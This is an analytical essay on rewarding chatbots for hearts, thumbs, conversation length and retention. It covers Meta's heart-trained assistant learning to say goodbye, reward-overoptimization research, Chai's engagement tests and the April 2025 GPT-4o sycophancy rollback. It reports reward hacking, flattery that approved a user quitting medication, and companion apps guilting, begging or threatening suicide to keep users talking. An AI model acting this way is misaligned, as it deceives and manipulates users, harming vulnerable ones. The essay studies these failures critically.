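Han and colleagues wanted a reaction that was common enough to learn from, clearly positive or negative, and linked to lasting satisfaction. To test the link, they checked whether people's reactions on their first day with Meta AI predicted who was still active 8 to 14 days later, controlling for differences such as how many prompts people sent that day. A share of hearts ten percentage points higher was associated with 8% higher odds of staying active. The same difference was associated with 5% higher odds for thumbs-up and 7% lower odds for thumbs-down.

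The link between hearts and retention is a weak reason to prefer hearts to thumbs, because thumbs-down predicted retention almost as strongly. It's also only a correlation, since a cheerful person may give more hearts and be more likely to come back, whatever the chatbot writes. Using hearts as a reward assumes that replies that earn more hearts also make users more likely to return.

Even if the link were entirely causal, the effect would be small at the scale of Meta's experiment. Users put hearts on about 0.1% of messages, so Meta's largest increase, 28%, added only about 0.028 percentage points. If the regression measured hearts per message, an increase of that size would raise the odds of staying by about 0.02%.

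### Predicting a heart

A million random messages would contain about 1,000 hearts, so a classifier could be right 99.9% of the time by never predicting one. Han and colleagues therefore assembled a million examples in which 10% of the replies had hearts. They trained a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters to read up to ten turns of conversation, the latest request and the reply, and to predict whether the reply had a heart.

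Raising the share of hearts makes every prediction too high. Among all messages the odds of a heart are 1 to 999, and in the training data they are 1 to 9, which is 111 times higher. If a certain kind of reply has a hearts for every b replies without one, its odds rise from a/b to 111 × a/b, provided that the developer samples at random from the replies with hearts and from those without. Every kind of reply gets the same factor, so in log odds

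score after raising = true score + log 111 = true score + 4.7

A reply with a true 0.05% chance of a heart gets a prediction of 5.3%, and one with a 0.2% chance gets 18.2%, so the second still ranks above the first. Training depends only on the gaps between scores. If the reward is the log odds, the shift doesn't affect training because it raises both scores by the same amount. If the reward is the probability, the gap grows from 0.15 to 12.9 percentage points, and the same weight on hearts has a much larger effect on training.

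Real classifiers follow this rule approximately. Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, discarded cases from the larger class until both classes were the same size, and the average error in predicted probabilities rose from 0.052 to 0.186. The classifiers' ability to rank a positive case above a negative one hardly changed, falling from 0.850 to 0.839 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

On the same scale, Meta's reward model scored 0.85 on later conversations, meaning it ranked a reply with a heart above one without in 85% of pairs. But the two replies usually come from different conversations, so, as with thumbs, the requests may explain part of the difference. Han and colleagues tested how much this matters on a public dataset from Anthropic. A classifier trained on single labels from separate conversations was only 3% less accurate at picking the better of two replies than a model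 trained on pairs. Those labels came from comparisons of helpfulness, though, and hearts may depend more on the conversation.

The heart model mostly learned about tone. It gave high scores to warm, encouraging messages and to farewells, but was poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones. It also gave low scores to appropriate refusals. Filtering such examples out of the training data helped only slightly, so the researchers kept them and used a separate safety reward to compensate.

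Before using the model as a reward, Han and colleagues tested how well it predicted changes in the rate of heart reactions. They used it to score replies to the same 10,000 prompts from ten earlier versions of the assistant, none trained directly on hearts. The average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes Meta had seen in live tests. With only ten versions, the true correlation could plausibly be from about 0.80 to 0.99, which is still high. They concluded that Meta could use the score, alongside other checks, to stop the release of a version that users would like less.

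A high correlation among ordinary versions doesn't show that the score is safe to train on. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking as what happens when the measured reward correlates with the true reward for the starting model's behaviour, but maximising it leaves the true reward lower than before. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible replies. Two have a probability of 49% each, and the reward ranks them correctly. The third is the worst and has a probability of only 2%, but an irrelevant feature gives it the highest reward. The reward therefore looks accurate before training, but training on it makes the worst reply common.

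### Three versions in a live test

All three versions started from Llama 3 70B. The reward weights were 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety, with hearts weighted at 0 in the "baseline" version, 0.1 in the "moderate" one and 0.3 in the "aggressive" one. Each reward had its own set of prompts. In the live test, each version answered at least a million prompts.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
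|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in live hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average score from the heart model | 0.0221 | 0.0260 | 0.0293 |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| False refusals on test prompts | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Per million messages, the baseline received about 1,000 hearts, the moderate version 1,097 and the aggressive version 1,280. The 95% confidence interval is 0.7% to 19% for the moderate version's gain and 19% to 37% for the aggressive version's. Han and colleagues calculated these intervals as if every prompt were independent, but one person sends many prompts, so the real uncertainty is larger. The moderate version's gain could be due to chance, but the aggressive version's almost certainly isn't.

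Han and colleagues report that helpfulness fell by 4% in the moderate version and 16% in the aggressive version. These percentages depend on where the developer sets the zero of the helpfulness scores, so the gaps of 0.07 and 0.25 are more informative. Meta trained the helpfulness model with the Bradley-Terry formula, under which these gaps mean that the baseline's reply would win about 52% of comparisons with the moderate version's and 56% with the aggressive version's. The loss is modest by the model's estimate, but Meta reports no human comparisons of the three versions.

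Safety violations rose by 1.4 points in the moderate version and 1.3 in the aggressive one, relative increases of about an eighth and a ninth. Tripling the weight on hearts therefore made the assistant less helpful but no less safe. The test uses prompts designed to provoke unsafe replies, so ordinary users would encounter far fewer. False refusals fell slightly, which is consistent with a reward that gives refusals lower scores, but such small changes are uncertain without margins of error.

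Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support, and casual chat and companionship, where hearts had also been most common in the training data. Replies became more cheerful and had more exclamation marks, but their average length changed by no more than 2%.

### Why the assistant learned to say goodbye

People often put a heart on the last message of a conversation. For example, a user who has what she needs says thank you, the chatbot wishes her a good day, and she adds a heart before leaving. In Meta's training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to have a heart. The user's good mood and her decision to leave led to both the goodbye and the heart, but the reward model learned only that the two go together. Training then made goodbyes more common in conversations that users did not want to end.

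In one conversation, a user typed gibberish several times and the aggressive version said goodbye after each message. It did this most often when a message was unclear. Han and colleagues saw no such repetition in the moderate version and recorded no visible reward hacking. Yet in one of their examples, the moderate version answers a user's greeting with "It was nice chatting with you" and wishes them a wonderful day.

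Both versions trained on hearts also ended their replies with a question about half as often as the baseline. A question invites the user to write back, so the user is less likely to close the conversation with a heart on that reply. When a user said their day was going badly, the baseline ended by asking what was on their mind, while the moderate version ended with encouragement and a list of resources.

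The goodbyes account for little of the rise in hearts. Even if each added goodbye had doubled the chance of a heart, raising their share of replies from 0.72% to 2.8% would have increased hearts by only 2 or 3%. Most of the 28% rise probably came from the warmer tone. Meta could therefore have banned the word "bye" and kept nearly all of the gain, along with most of the reward's other effects. It is harder to tell whether the extra warmth was itself a reward hack, because a heart, like a thumbs-up, doesn't show what the user liked.

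### How well the aims were balanced

Han and colleagues conclude that the three aims are mostly compatible if developers choose the weights carefully. In their introduction, they report up to 28% more hearts "while maintaining helpfulness and safety", but the version with 28% more hearts lost the most helpfulness and was also less safe than the baseline. The moderate version comes closer to the claim because it lost only a little helpfulness, but its safety fell just as much and its gain in hearts is uncertain.

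Han and colleagues also don't report whether users of the three versions came back at different rates. Meta chose hearts partly because they predict retention, so this result would best test that choice. An assistant that keeps ending conversations might lose users even as it collects hearts. They don't report thumbs-down rates either. Since 999 messages in 1,000 get no heart, a version could please the few people who give hearts and annoy many others.

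Han and colleagues also did not compare the three versions' factual accuracy, although they knew that the heart model was bad at judging it. The helpfulness reward may have prevented some errors, but the helpfulness score fell. They also didn't test whether the warmer versions agreed with users more often. Cheng and colleagues' experiments showed that warmth and agreement are different, but confusing them can do harm in relationship support, where hearts rose most. To address the goodbyes, Han and colleagues suggest rewarding hearts only when a reply already scores well on helpfulness, but they left this for later work.

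### What happens when training pushes a reward too far

Researchers at OpenAI had already measured how a learned reward fails when a chatbot is optimised too heavily for it. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges and treated its scores as correct. They trained smaller reward models on its judgements, then used these to select a chatbot's replies or to train the chatbot. As optimisation continued, the smaller model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and later fell.

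If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score followed

best of N: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

α describes how quickly the replies improve at first, and β how quickly the reward model's errors erode that improvement. If α is 1 and β is 0.2, the gold score with best of N peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5, and the whole gain is gone when d is 5. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so developers could train against them for longer. In these experiments, a KL penalty worked like stopping early and did not produce a better gold score at a given distance.

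Gao and colleagues offer two explanations that fit the goodbyes. One is that a feature such as length may accompany good answers without making them good, so adding more of it doesn't help. The other is that training leads the assistant to give replies unlike any the reward model was trained on, such as a farewell in answer to a greeting.

If hearts are the true score, Meta's experiment had not reached the point where the true score falls. The heart model's average score rose by 18% and 33%, while live hearts rose by 9.7% and 28%. The model's scores are on the inflated scale, but *Challenges in the calibration of tree-based models for imbalanced classification* (2024) finds that correcting for resampling changes very small predictions by a nearly constant factor, so the percentage increases should be roughly comparable. Hearts rose less than predicted, but they were still rising at the highest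 weight. Helpfulness fell for a different reason, which is that people don't give hearts only for helpful answers. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this gap between the labels and what people really want, but their experiments leave it out. A more accurate heart model would have learned that a misplaced goodbye gets no hearts, but it would still have favoured a charming answer over a more useful one.

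Later work has found the same rise and fall elsewhere. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports it for methods like DPO, which train no separate reward model. Dropping the reward model therefore doesn't remove the problem. Collecting new judgements and retraining the reward model helps more. In simulations, *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found that the damage shrank over successive rounds of retraining, but the improvement levelled off after three rounds and some damage always remained.

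More feedback also helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit on the true gain that is roughly proportional to

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons behind the reward model and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. Once K exceeds log M, further training brings no more benefit and risks doing harm. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises this limit by only about 40%. Experiments with a large reward model as the judge matched the predicted effect of more data closely, but nobody has yet tested the formula on reactions from real users.

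Meta did see a live measure fall on another product, its character chatbots for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports that a reward model trained on users' conversations scored the twelfth version's replies higher than the previous version's in 70.7% of cases, when 50 to 65% was normal. A second reward model, trained on internal conversations, scored them higher in only 43.7%. In the live test, active users used the chatbots 2.9% less. The team has since treated a win rate above 65% as a warning.

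Nie and colleagues also trained models to predict hearts, thumbs and whether the user would continue the conversation. They judged these models too easy to exploit as a direct reward for reinforcement learning. They kept only the thumbs-up and continuation models, and used them to help pick example replies for supervised fine-tuning. Like hearts, thumbs-up clustered at the end of conversations, among thanks and good wishes. Users also tended to give a thumbs-up to the final answer rather than to a clarifying question, so the thumbs-up model learned to rate long answers above clarifying questions.

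## What happens when the reward is how long people keep talking?

A heart shows that a user liked something, but a developer can also reward a reply just because the user sent another message. In 2023, Irvine and colleagues tried this at Chai Research, whose companion app lets people chat with artificial friends, mentors and fictional characters. Their chatbot used GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, which they had trained further on novels because training on ordinary conversations had made its replies bland.

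### Chai's 30-day test

Irvine and colleagues labelled replies by what users did next. The continuation label marked a reply as good if the user kept writing, and the retry label marked it as good if the user didn't ask for a new one. The combined label required both.

The continuation label marks the last reply of every conversation as a failure. If a user says she is going to bed and the chatbot wishes her good night, that reply gets the same label as one so dull that she gives up.

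The researchers trained a small reward model on each label and used it to pick the highest-scoring of four replies. The chatbot's weights did not change, so the experiment tested selecting replies for engagement. This usually changes a chatbot's behaviour less than reinforcement learning can.

Each version served its own group of new users for 30 days. The table shows the changes relative to the same chatbot without a reward model.

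| Label | Conversation length | Share of replies regenerated | Users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| User keeps writing | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| User doesn't ask for a new reply | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

Longer conversations and returning users are therefore different targets. The version with the longest conversations had the smallest gain in retention, while the version trained on the retry label gained about twice as much and hardly changed conversation length. The margins of error for retention are about 4.5 points, so the gap between 12.1% and 24.7% is probably real, but the gap between 24.7% and 30.3% could be chance. According to the paper's abstract, a rise of up to 70% in conversation length "translates to" over 30% more retention, but in this test the version with 30% more retention lengthened conversations by only 16.8%.

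These are relative gains. If 10 in 100 new users normally remained after 30 days, a 30.3% increase would mean 13 in 100.

Irvine and colleagues don't explain why the retry label did so well. It is probably less noisy, because a user who asks for a new reply has rejected a particular one, while a user who stops writing may just have to go to work. A drop in rejected replies can't be the whole explanation, because the share of regenerated replies fell by about the same amount in all three versions.

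Conversations can become much longer without much change in any single reply. Suppose a user has a 10% chance of leaving after each reply, so the average conversation lasts ten replies. To make it 23.6% longer, that chance only has to fall to 1/12.36, or 8.1%, which is about one fewer departure per 50 replies. Reply speed also affects conversation length. When Irvine and colleagues delayed replies by a second, conversations became 3% shorter.

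A company's choice between these versions may depend on how it earns money. If the remaining users each have the same number of conversations, total messages on day 30 rise by about 39% with the continuation label (1.236 × 1.121), 29% with the retry label and 52% with both. A company that sells advertisements might then prefer the continuation label to the retry label, and one that sells monthly subscriptions might prefer the opposite.

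Chai also asked users to rate 5% of replies from one to four stars. Of these ratings, 84.3% were four stars and only 1.6% were one star. A reward model trained to predict at least two stars lengthened conversations by 8.7%, and one trained to predict at least three stars by 9.8%. Predicting four stars added only 1.2%, within the margin of error. Irvine and colleagues conclude that avoiding bad replies matters more than seeking the best ones. They give no retention figures for the star rewards, which would have been useful because the reward based on the retry label had little effect on length but still brought many users back.

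All of this depends on the assumption that captivated users stay longer and return. Irvine and colleagues did not measure whether the selected replies were accurate or safe, or whether the people who kept talking were better off.

### XiaoIce and Meta's characters

Developers used engagement as a target well before Chai's experiment. Microsoft released XiaoIce, a social chatbot, in China in 2014. *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2018) measures its success by conversation turns per session, the average number of exchanges in one conversation. XiaoIce averaged 23. *From Eliza to XiaoIce* (2018) reports one session of 7,151 turns, lasting more than 29 hours, and presents such long sessions as evidence of the chatbot's value to users.

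Zhou and colleagues knew that a chatbot could game this measure. One that keeps replying "I don't understand, what do you mean?" can prolong a conversation, but few people will want to talk to it again. A chatbot that quickly books a concert ticket shortens the conversation but gives the user a reason to return. They therefore averaged the measure over one to six months. They also counted active users, because people who leave for good drop out of the average. If bored users quit and only devoted ones remain, turns per session can rise while the chatbot gets worse.

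Meta's character chatbots provide better evidence about training, because Nie and colleagues changed the model's weights with the stated aim of raising engagement. Annotators judged which replies were more engaging, and a reward model trained on these judgments supplied most of the reward. From July 2024 to April 2025, seven of eight new versions raised engagement in seven-day A/B tests, by up to 8.8% on Meta's measure of breadth and 19.4% on its measure of depth. Training may not explain all of these gains, because the chatbots could also generate images during a chat, and the team says this feature contributed significantly.

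### What companion apps write when users say goodbye

Rewarding a chatbot for high ratings and rewarding it for keeping users talking can push it in opposite directions. The assistant that Han and colleagues trained on hearts said goodbye too readily. With a continuation label, the last reply never earns a reward, so a chatbot would learn to avoid farewells and give the user something to answer. In its summary of *Blurring Reality*, a podcast episode that Chai sponsored, the website VoiceRank describes an AI trained for engagement that starts ending every message with a question, but the summary includes no measurements.

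Some companion apps go further and try to manipulate users into staying when they say goodbye, for example through guilt or a hint at a secret. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) had GPT-4o play the user in 200 conversations on each of six popular apps, saying goodbye after four exchanges. They found manipulation in 59% of the replies to the goodbye from PolyBuzz, 57% from Talkie, 31% from Replika, 26.5% from Character.ai and 13.5% from Chai. They found none from Flourish, a wellness app run as a public benefit corporation. The paper's headline average of 37% excludes Flourish, and the average for all six apps is 31%.

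The audit can't show that training for engagement caused these tactics, because a character's description, the company's hidden instructions or the fiction in the training data could produce the same lines. Chai, which still named engagement as its main objective in *Blending Is All You Need* (2024), had the lowest rate of the five apps that used such tactics. Its low rate doesn't rule out an effect of such training either, because the other companies may also have trained for engagement. To find out, researchers would have to compare the same chatbot's farewells before and after such training, but De Freitas and colleagues had no access to the companies' models.

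Experiments tested whether the tactics work. In one, 1,161 people chatted with a GPT-4 companion for 15 minutes, said goodbye, and received one of six scripted replies. They could then leave or continue for up to ten minutes. In another, 1,137 people read a short exchange that ended with one of these replies (the ordinary farewell was worded differently) and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

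| Reply to the goodbye | Further messages | Further seconds | Intention to quit (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary farewell | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Has "one more thing" to say | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Begs the user not to leave | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

All five tactics kept people talking, so a reward for conversation length would favour them. Enjoyment explained none of the increase. Curiosity explained part of it when the chatbot had one more thing to say, and anger contributed to the extra messages in general. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that continued and found that 75% of users had repeated that they wanted to leave.

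A reward for retention would probably discourage chatbots from begging, making demands or pretending to use force, since these tactics made people more inclined to quit. It would do little to discourage the "one more thing" reply, which kept people talking longest without making them more likely to say they would quit. But participants were judging an invented app, and someone attached to a real companion may react differently.

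Apps also keep users through features that don't depend on what the language model writes, so changing the model's reward function would not remove them. Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Games with My Heart*, examined five popular companion apps and found features such as levels, daily tasks and, in an app called Linky, slot-machine games. When a user closes a chat in HiWaifu, a pop-up suggests similar characters.

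In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 young adults who had been in a romantic relationship with an AI companion, and collected chat excerpts from most of them. The companions coaxed users to keep talking and asked to be looked after, and one threatened suicide when the user suggested breaking up. This evidence has a similar limit, because the excerpts show what the companions wrote but not whether the cause was training, instructions or the role-play itself.

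### Heavy use and dependence

Training on conversation length could still produce such behaviour without anyone intending it. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis et al., 2026) analysed about 391,000 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. On average, conversations went on more than twice as long after the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest as they did after other messages. They went on more than 50% longer after the chatbot presented itself as sentient.

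Romance may not have made these conversations longer, since someone already absorbed in a chatbot may both talk longer and fall in love with it. But a reward model that predicts whether a user will continue can learn the correlation whatever its cause, as Meta's heart model did with goodbyes. Most of these conversations were with GPT-4o, a general-purpose model, so they suggest what a reward for length might favour but don't show the effects of actually using one.

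The harm from longer use is also hard to measure, because people choose how much to talk. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, a study by MIT and OpenAI, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. At the end, those who had used it longer were lonelier, more dependent on the chatbot and less sociable than those who had used it less, even after the researchers allowed for participants' starting scores. However, people who became lonelier for other reasons during the month may have turned to the chatbot more.

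Fang and colleagues randomly assigned participants to use a chatbot by text or with one of two voices. People with the more expressive voice talked for 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 minutes for text. At equal amounts of use, they were slightly less lonely and less dependent than people who used text. This comparison isn't fully randomised, because the voice affected how long people talked. Every participant used a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether using one was better or worse than not using one.

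In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested a chatbot's manner more directly. They adjusted the internal activity of Llama 3.1 70B to make it either seek or avoid a relationship with the user. When seeking one, it would, for instance, claim feelings and disclose more about itself. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to different versions for a short conversation every weekday for four weeks.

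On a 100-point scale, participants found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones in the first conversation, but only 4 points more by the twentieth. Ratings of single conversations, which developers often use for training, would therefore overstate how much people go on liking such a chatbot. With the relationship-seeking versions, participants were nevertheless about 6 points sadder when conversations ended and 6 points keener to seek AI companionship in the future. These versions did not improve participants' emotional or social health, and participants did not find them more helpful. Moderate relationship-seeking appealed to people more than the strongest version did.

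### Whether people return to what they value

Developers can argue that adults come back to things they value, and that an entertaining chatbot is no more suspect than a novel that keeps its readers up late. On its blog, Chai Research writes that improving its models "directly translates to better user experiences, engagement and retention". In the company's 30-day test, choosing replies that users were less likely to reject brought more of them back but hardly lengthened conversations. This gives the argument some support, since we would expect the same result if people return to a better product.

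Long conversations are not necessarily harmful. *Chatbot Companionship* (2024), a survey of people who actively use companion chatbots, found no significant direct link between session length and loneliness, only an indirect one through problematic use. A developer who tries only to shorten sessions could therefore take a harmless pleasure away from some users and miss others who are in trouble.

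The trial by Kirk and colleagues supports the developers' argument for many people but not for all. Over the four weeks, 45% of participants came to like the chatbot more and grew sadder at parting from it, which the researchers treat as a sign of wanting it more. Another 23% came to want it more while liking it less. The researchers set the timetable, so nobody knows how often either group would have come back unprompted. But if wanting the chatbot leads people to return, training it for retention would reward both outcomes. Kirk and colleagues estimate that for every 23 people given a relationship-seeking chatbot instead of a relationship-avoiding one, one additional person would come to want it more while liking it less. When the conversations were also about emotional and personal matters, the estimate was one in 11.

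## Why did ChatGPT start flattering its users in April 2025?

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model, and withdrew it within days because it flattered people. The update included several changes, one of which was a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI published two accounts of what went wrong, and many of its employees later spoke to reporters, so outsiders know more about this failure than about most others.

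### Four days in April

OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that it had "improved both intelligence and personality", according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025). Users soon began to post ChatGPT replies full of extravagant praise. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, the blogger Simon Willison (2025) quotes a favourite, ChatGPT's response to a joke plan for selling excrement on a stick. It called the idea "absolutely brilliant" and, by the user's account, recommended investing 30,000 dollars.

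In a more worrying exchange reported by CNN (2025), a user wrote about having stopped taking medication and begun a spiritual awakening, and ChatGPT replied, "I am so proud of you." Unlike the man with the blood pressure tablets, who disliked good advice, this user got approval for a decision that may have been dangerous. Gerken reports in *Update that made ChatGPT 'dangerously' sycophantic pulled* that OpenAI declined to comment on the case.

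Screenshots show that the model could write such replies, but not how often it did. Some users were also testing it. In an example from *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, someone pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger, and ChatGPT supplied them. The reply was harmful, but the user had asked for it, so it is weaker evidence that the model's behaviour had changed than unprompted praise would be.

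Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model reads before each conversation. *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts* (Willison, 2025) shows that the old prompt instructed the model to match the user's "vibe" and tone, and that the new one instructed it to "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". An OpenAI employee initially blamed the old prompt, but OpenAI later confirmed that the "vibe" instruction was not the cause and that the new wording was a stopgap. As Nathan Lambert pointed out in his newsletter Interconnects, the company had changed the model's weights as well as its instructions, so a new prompt could only soften the behaviour. On Monday 28 April, OpenAI began to restore an earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

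Sources disagree about which version OpenAI restored when it withdrew the April update. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* names one from November 2024, while Hill and Valentino-DeVries name one from late March 2025, known inside the company as GG. They interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, so their account is probably better. Altman had complained that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and GG was one of them, but OpenAI kept it for its gains in mathematics, science and coding. If they are right, the rollback removed the most obvious flattery but not all of it, and some of the problem was older than the April update.

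### OpenAI's explanation

OpenAI's short account, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, blamed the flattery on too much focus on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. In a longer account on 2 May, OpenAI explained that the update combined several candidate improvements that had each looked beneficial on its own, including better use of user feedback, changes to memory and fresher data. One of them added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

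OpenAI's "early assessment" was that each change may have contributed, and that together they "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had been keeping sycophancy in check. OpenAI said user feedback had probably amplified the shift, because it sometimes favours agreeable replies. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence that it did so in general.

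This explanation is plausible. A new reward can dilute an old one even when the two don't conflict. Here they probably did, because the main reward discouraged flattery and users' ratings may have encouraged it. Lambert's newsletter suggests that sycophancy is also likely when the person who wrote the prompt judges the answer, as ChatGPT's users do.

But neither account gives the weight on any reward or the size of any change's effect. OpenAI also published no test of the update with the thumbs reward removed. That would be the most informative experiment, because it would show whether the reward was necessary for the flattery or whether the other changes could have produced most of it without the thumbs. Testing each change separately can't settle this, because a change that does no harm alone may do harm once another has weakened the main reward.

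The two accounts also leave it unclear how new the use of thumbs ratings was. The shorter one says OpenAI already used these ratings to teach its models, while the longer one calls the April reward "additional". OpenAI may have used the ratings differently before, or given them less weight.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that teams inside the company who examined the update reached a firmer conclusion, that its training had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. The thumbs reward therefore probably contributed, but it may not have been the only cause, given the other changes and the complaints about the March version.

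### Why the launch tests missed it

The update did well on everything OpenAI measured with numbers. Offline tests, which use fixed sets of prompts, showed good results for mathematics, coding and chat. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered malicious use and high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. No launch test measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published rules for its models discouraged it. Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022. OpenAI researchers were working on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the launch process.

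The A/B test was also encouraging. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that OpenAI tried a handful of candidates on users, who preferred the replies of the version called HH and were more likely to come back to it daily.

Only people who had talked to the model gave any warning. OpenAI wrote that some expert testers felt its behaviour was "slightly off", but that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, however, report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to validate users and prolong conversations, and that three employees recalled the team opening a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion took place outside the formal tests. OpenAI launched the update because the users who tried it had responded well, and later called this decision "the wrong call".

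An A/B test judged by ratings could not have caught this fault. Suppose an update to the chatbot that comments on job application letters raises the share of flattering replies from 20% to 89%, which raises the share of thumbs-up ratings from 63% to 73%. With 10,000 ratings for each version, the standard error of that difference is less than 0.7 points, so the test would show a clear success. Even if the new version also gave worse advice, and users noticed and rated it 4 points lower for that, it would still score 6 points higher than the old version.

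More ratings would not reveal the fault. They reduce random error, but the users in the test favour flattery just as the users in the training data did, so both sets of ratings contain the same bias. The test confirms that training achieved its target but can't show that the target was wrong. Counting flattering replies would reveal the fault with far less data. In 100 replies from each version, a reader would find about 20 flattering ones from the old version and 89 from the new one.

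Counting return visits would not have helped either, since HH apparently won on those too. In its short account, OpenAI promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight, but if the company measured that by whether people came back the next day, the flattering version would still have looked better.

Two things may explain why users in the A/B test liked a model that the public mocked within two days. The people who complained online were the most vocal users, and the average user may have kept liking it. Praise may also lose its value once people learn that others get it too. A user in a small test who is told his idea is genius can't easily find out that other users are being told the same thing.

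### How OpenAI used "user signals"

Reporting from late 2025 suggests that OpenAI had relied on users' preferences well before April. *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off* (Low, 2025) reproduces a Wall Street Journal article by Sam Schechner and colleagues. People who had worked on the models told the Journal that OpenAI trained GPT-4o on users' choices between two replies, and that ChatGPT showed such pairs millions of times a day. OpenAI internally called the method LUPO, for "local user preference optimization".

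Before GPT-4o's release in May 2024, versions trained heavily on these choices showed little improvement in science or reasoning, but they did far better than expected on LM Arena, a website where people compare anonymous chatbots. The approach also increased the number of daily ChatGPT users, a rise one person called a "wow" bump. Engineers kept using it in later updates, although some staff had warned that relying on it too heavily could make the model unsafe.

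If this is right, user feedback could still explain the sycophancy of the March version, because training on users' choices between replies could have encouraged flattery before OpenAI added the thumbs reward. That earlier sycophancy does make the thumbs reward less likely to be the whole explanation. However, the Journal's sources are anonymous, and their account doesn't separate the effect of this training from the effects of OpenAI's other changes.

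In early 2023, OpenAI hired a company to measure how often people used ChatGPT. Nick Turley, who now runs the product, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that this was controversial at the time. By April 2025, the share of users who came back daily or weekly had become an important measure. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe it as a way to choose between finished versions, not as a reward during training. Choosing the best of a handful of versions is like best-of-N selection applied to whole models, which is a much weaker pressure than reinforcement learning. But it can still pick the most flattering version, especially if training has already made some versions flattering.

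OpenAI defended both practices. Its spokesperson Hannah Wong told the Times that the company treats return visits as a sign that people find ChatGPT useful. The company told the Journal that it balances user feedback with expert review, safety systems and testing, and had adjusted its training so that feedback would not have too much influence.

The company kept using both measures. In October 2025, Turley told staff that the newer, safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo with a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. In early December, Altman told employees to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals". According to the Journal, he thought OpenAI had dealt with the worst effects of the approach and could now benefit from it.

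### Promised changes and the end of GPT-4o

In its account of 2 May, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to treat problems of personality, reliability and deception as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some models early, and announce small updates along with their known limitations. The promise to block releases over such problems addresses the April mistake most directly, because it would let testers' judgement outweigh good ratings, but how well it works depends on decisions that outsiders rarely see.

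In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, a less agreeable model. Many users complained that it was cold, and some felt they had lost a friend. Within days Altman restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. OpenAI also made GPT-5 warmer, adding touches such as "Good question". In its announcement, which a user quotes in the forum thread *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, OpenAI said its internal tests found no rise in sycophancy. This is possible, since a chatbot can be friendly without agreeing with the user.

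OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day and that complaints about losing it had shaped the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, estimates that this share amounted to about 100,000 people. It understates the demand, because non-paying users could not choose GPT-4o. Some users protested again, and others tried to rebuild the chatbot through OpenAI's developer interface, where GPT-4o remained available.

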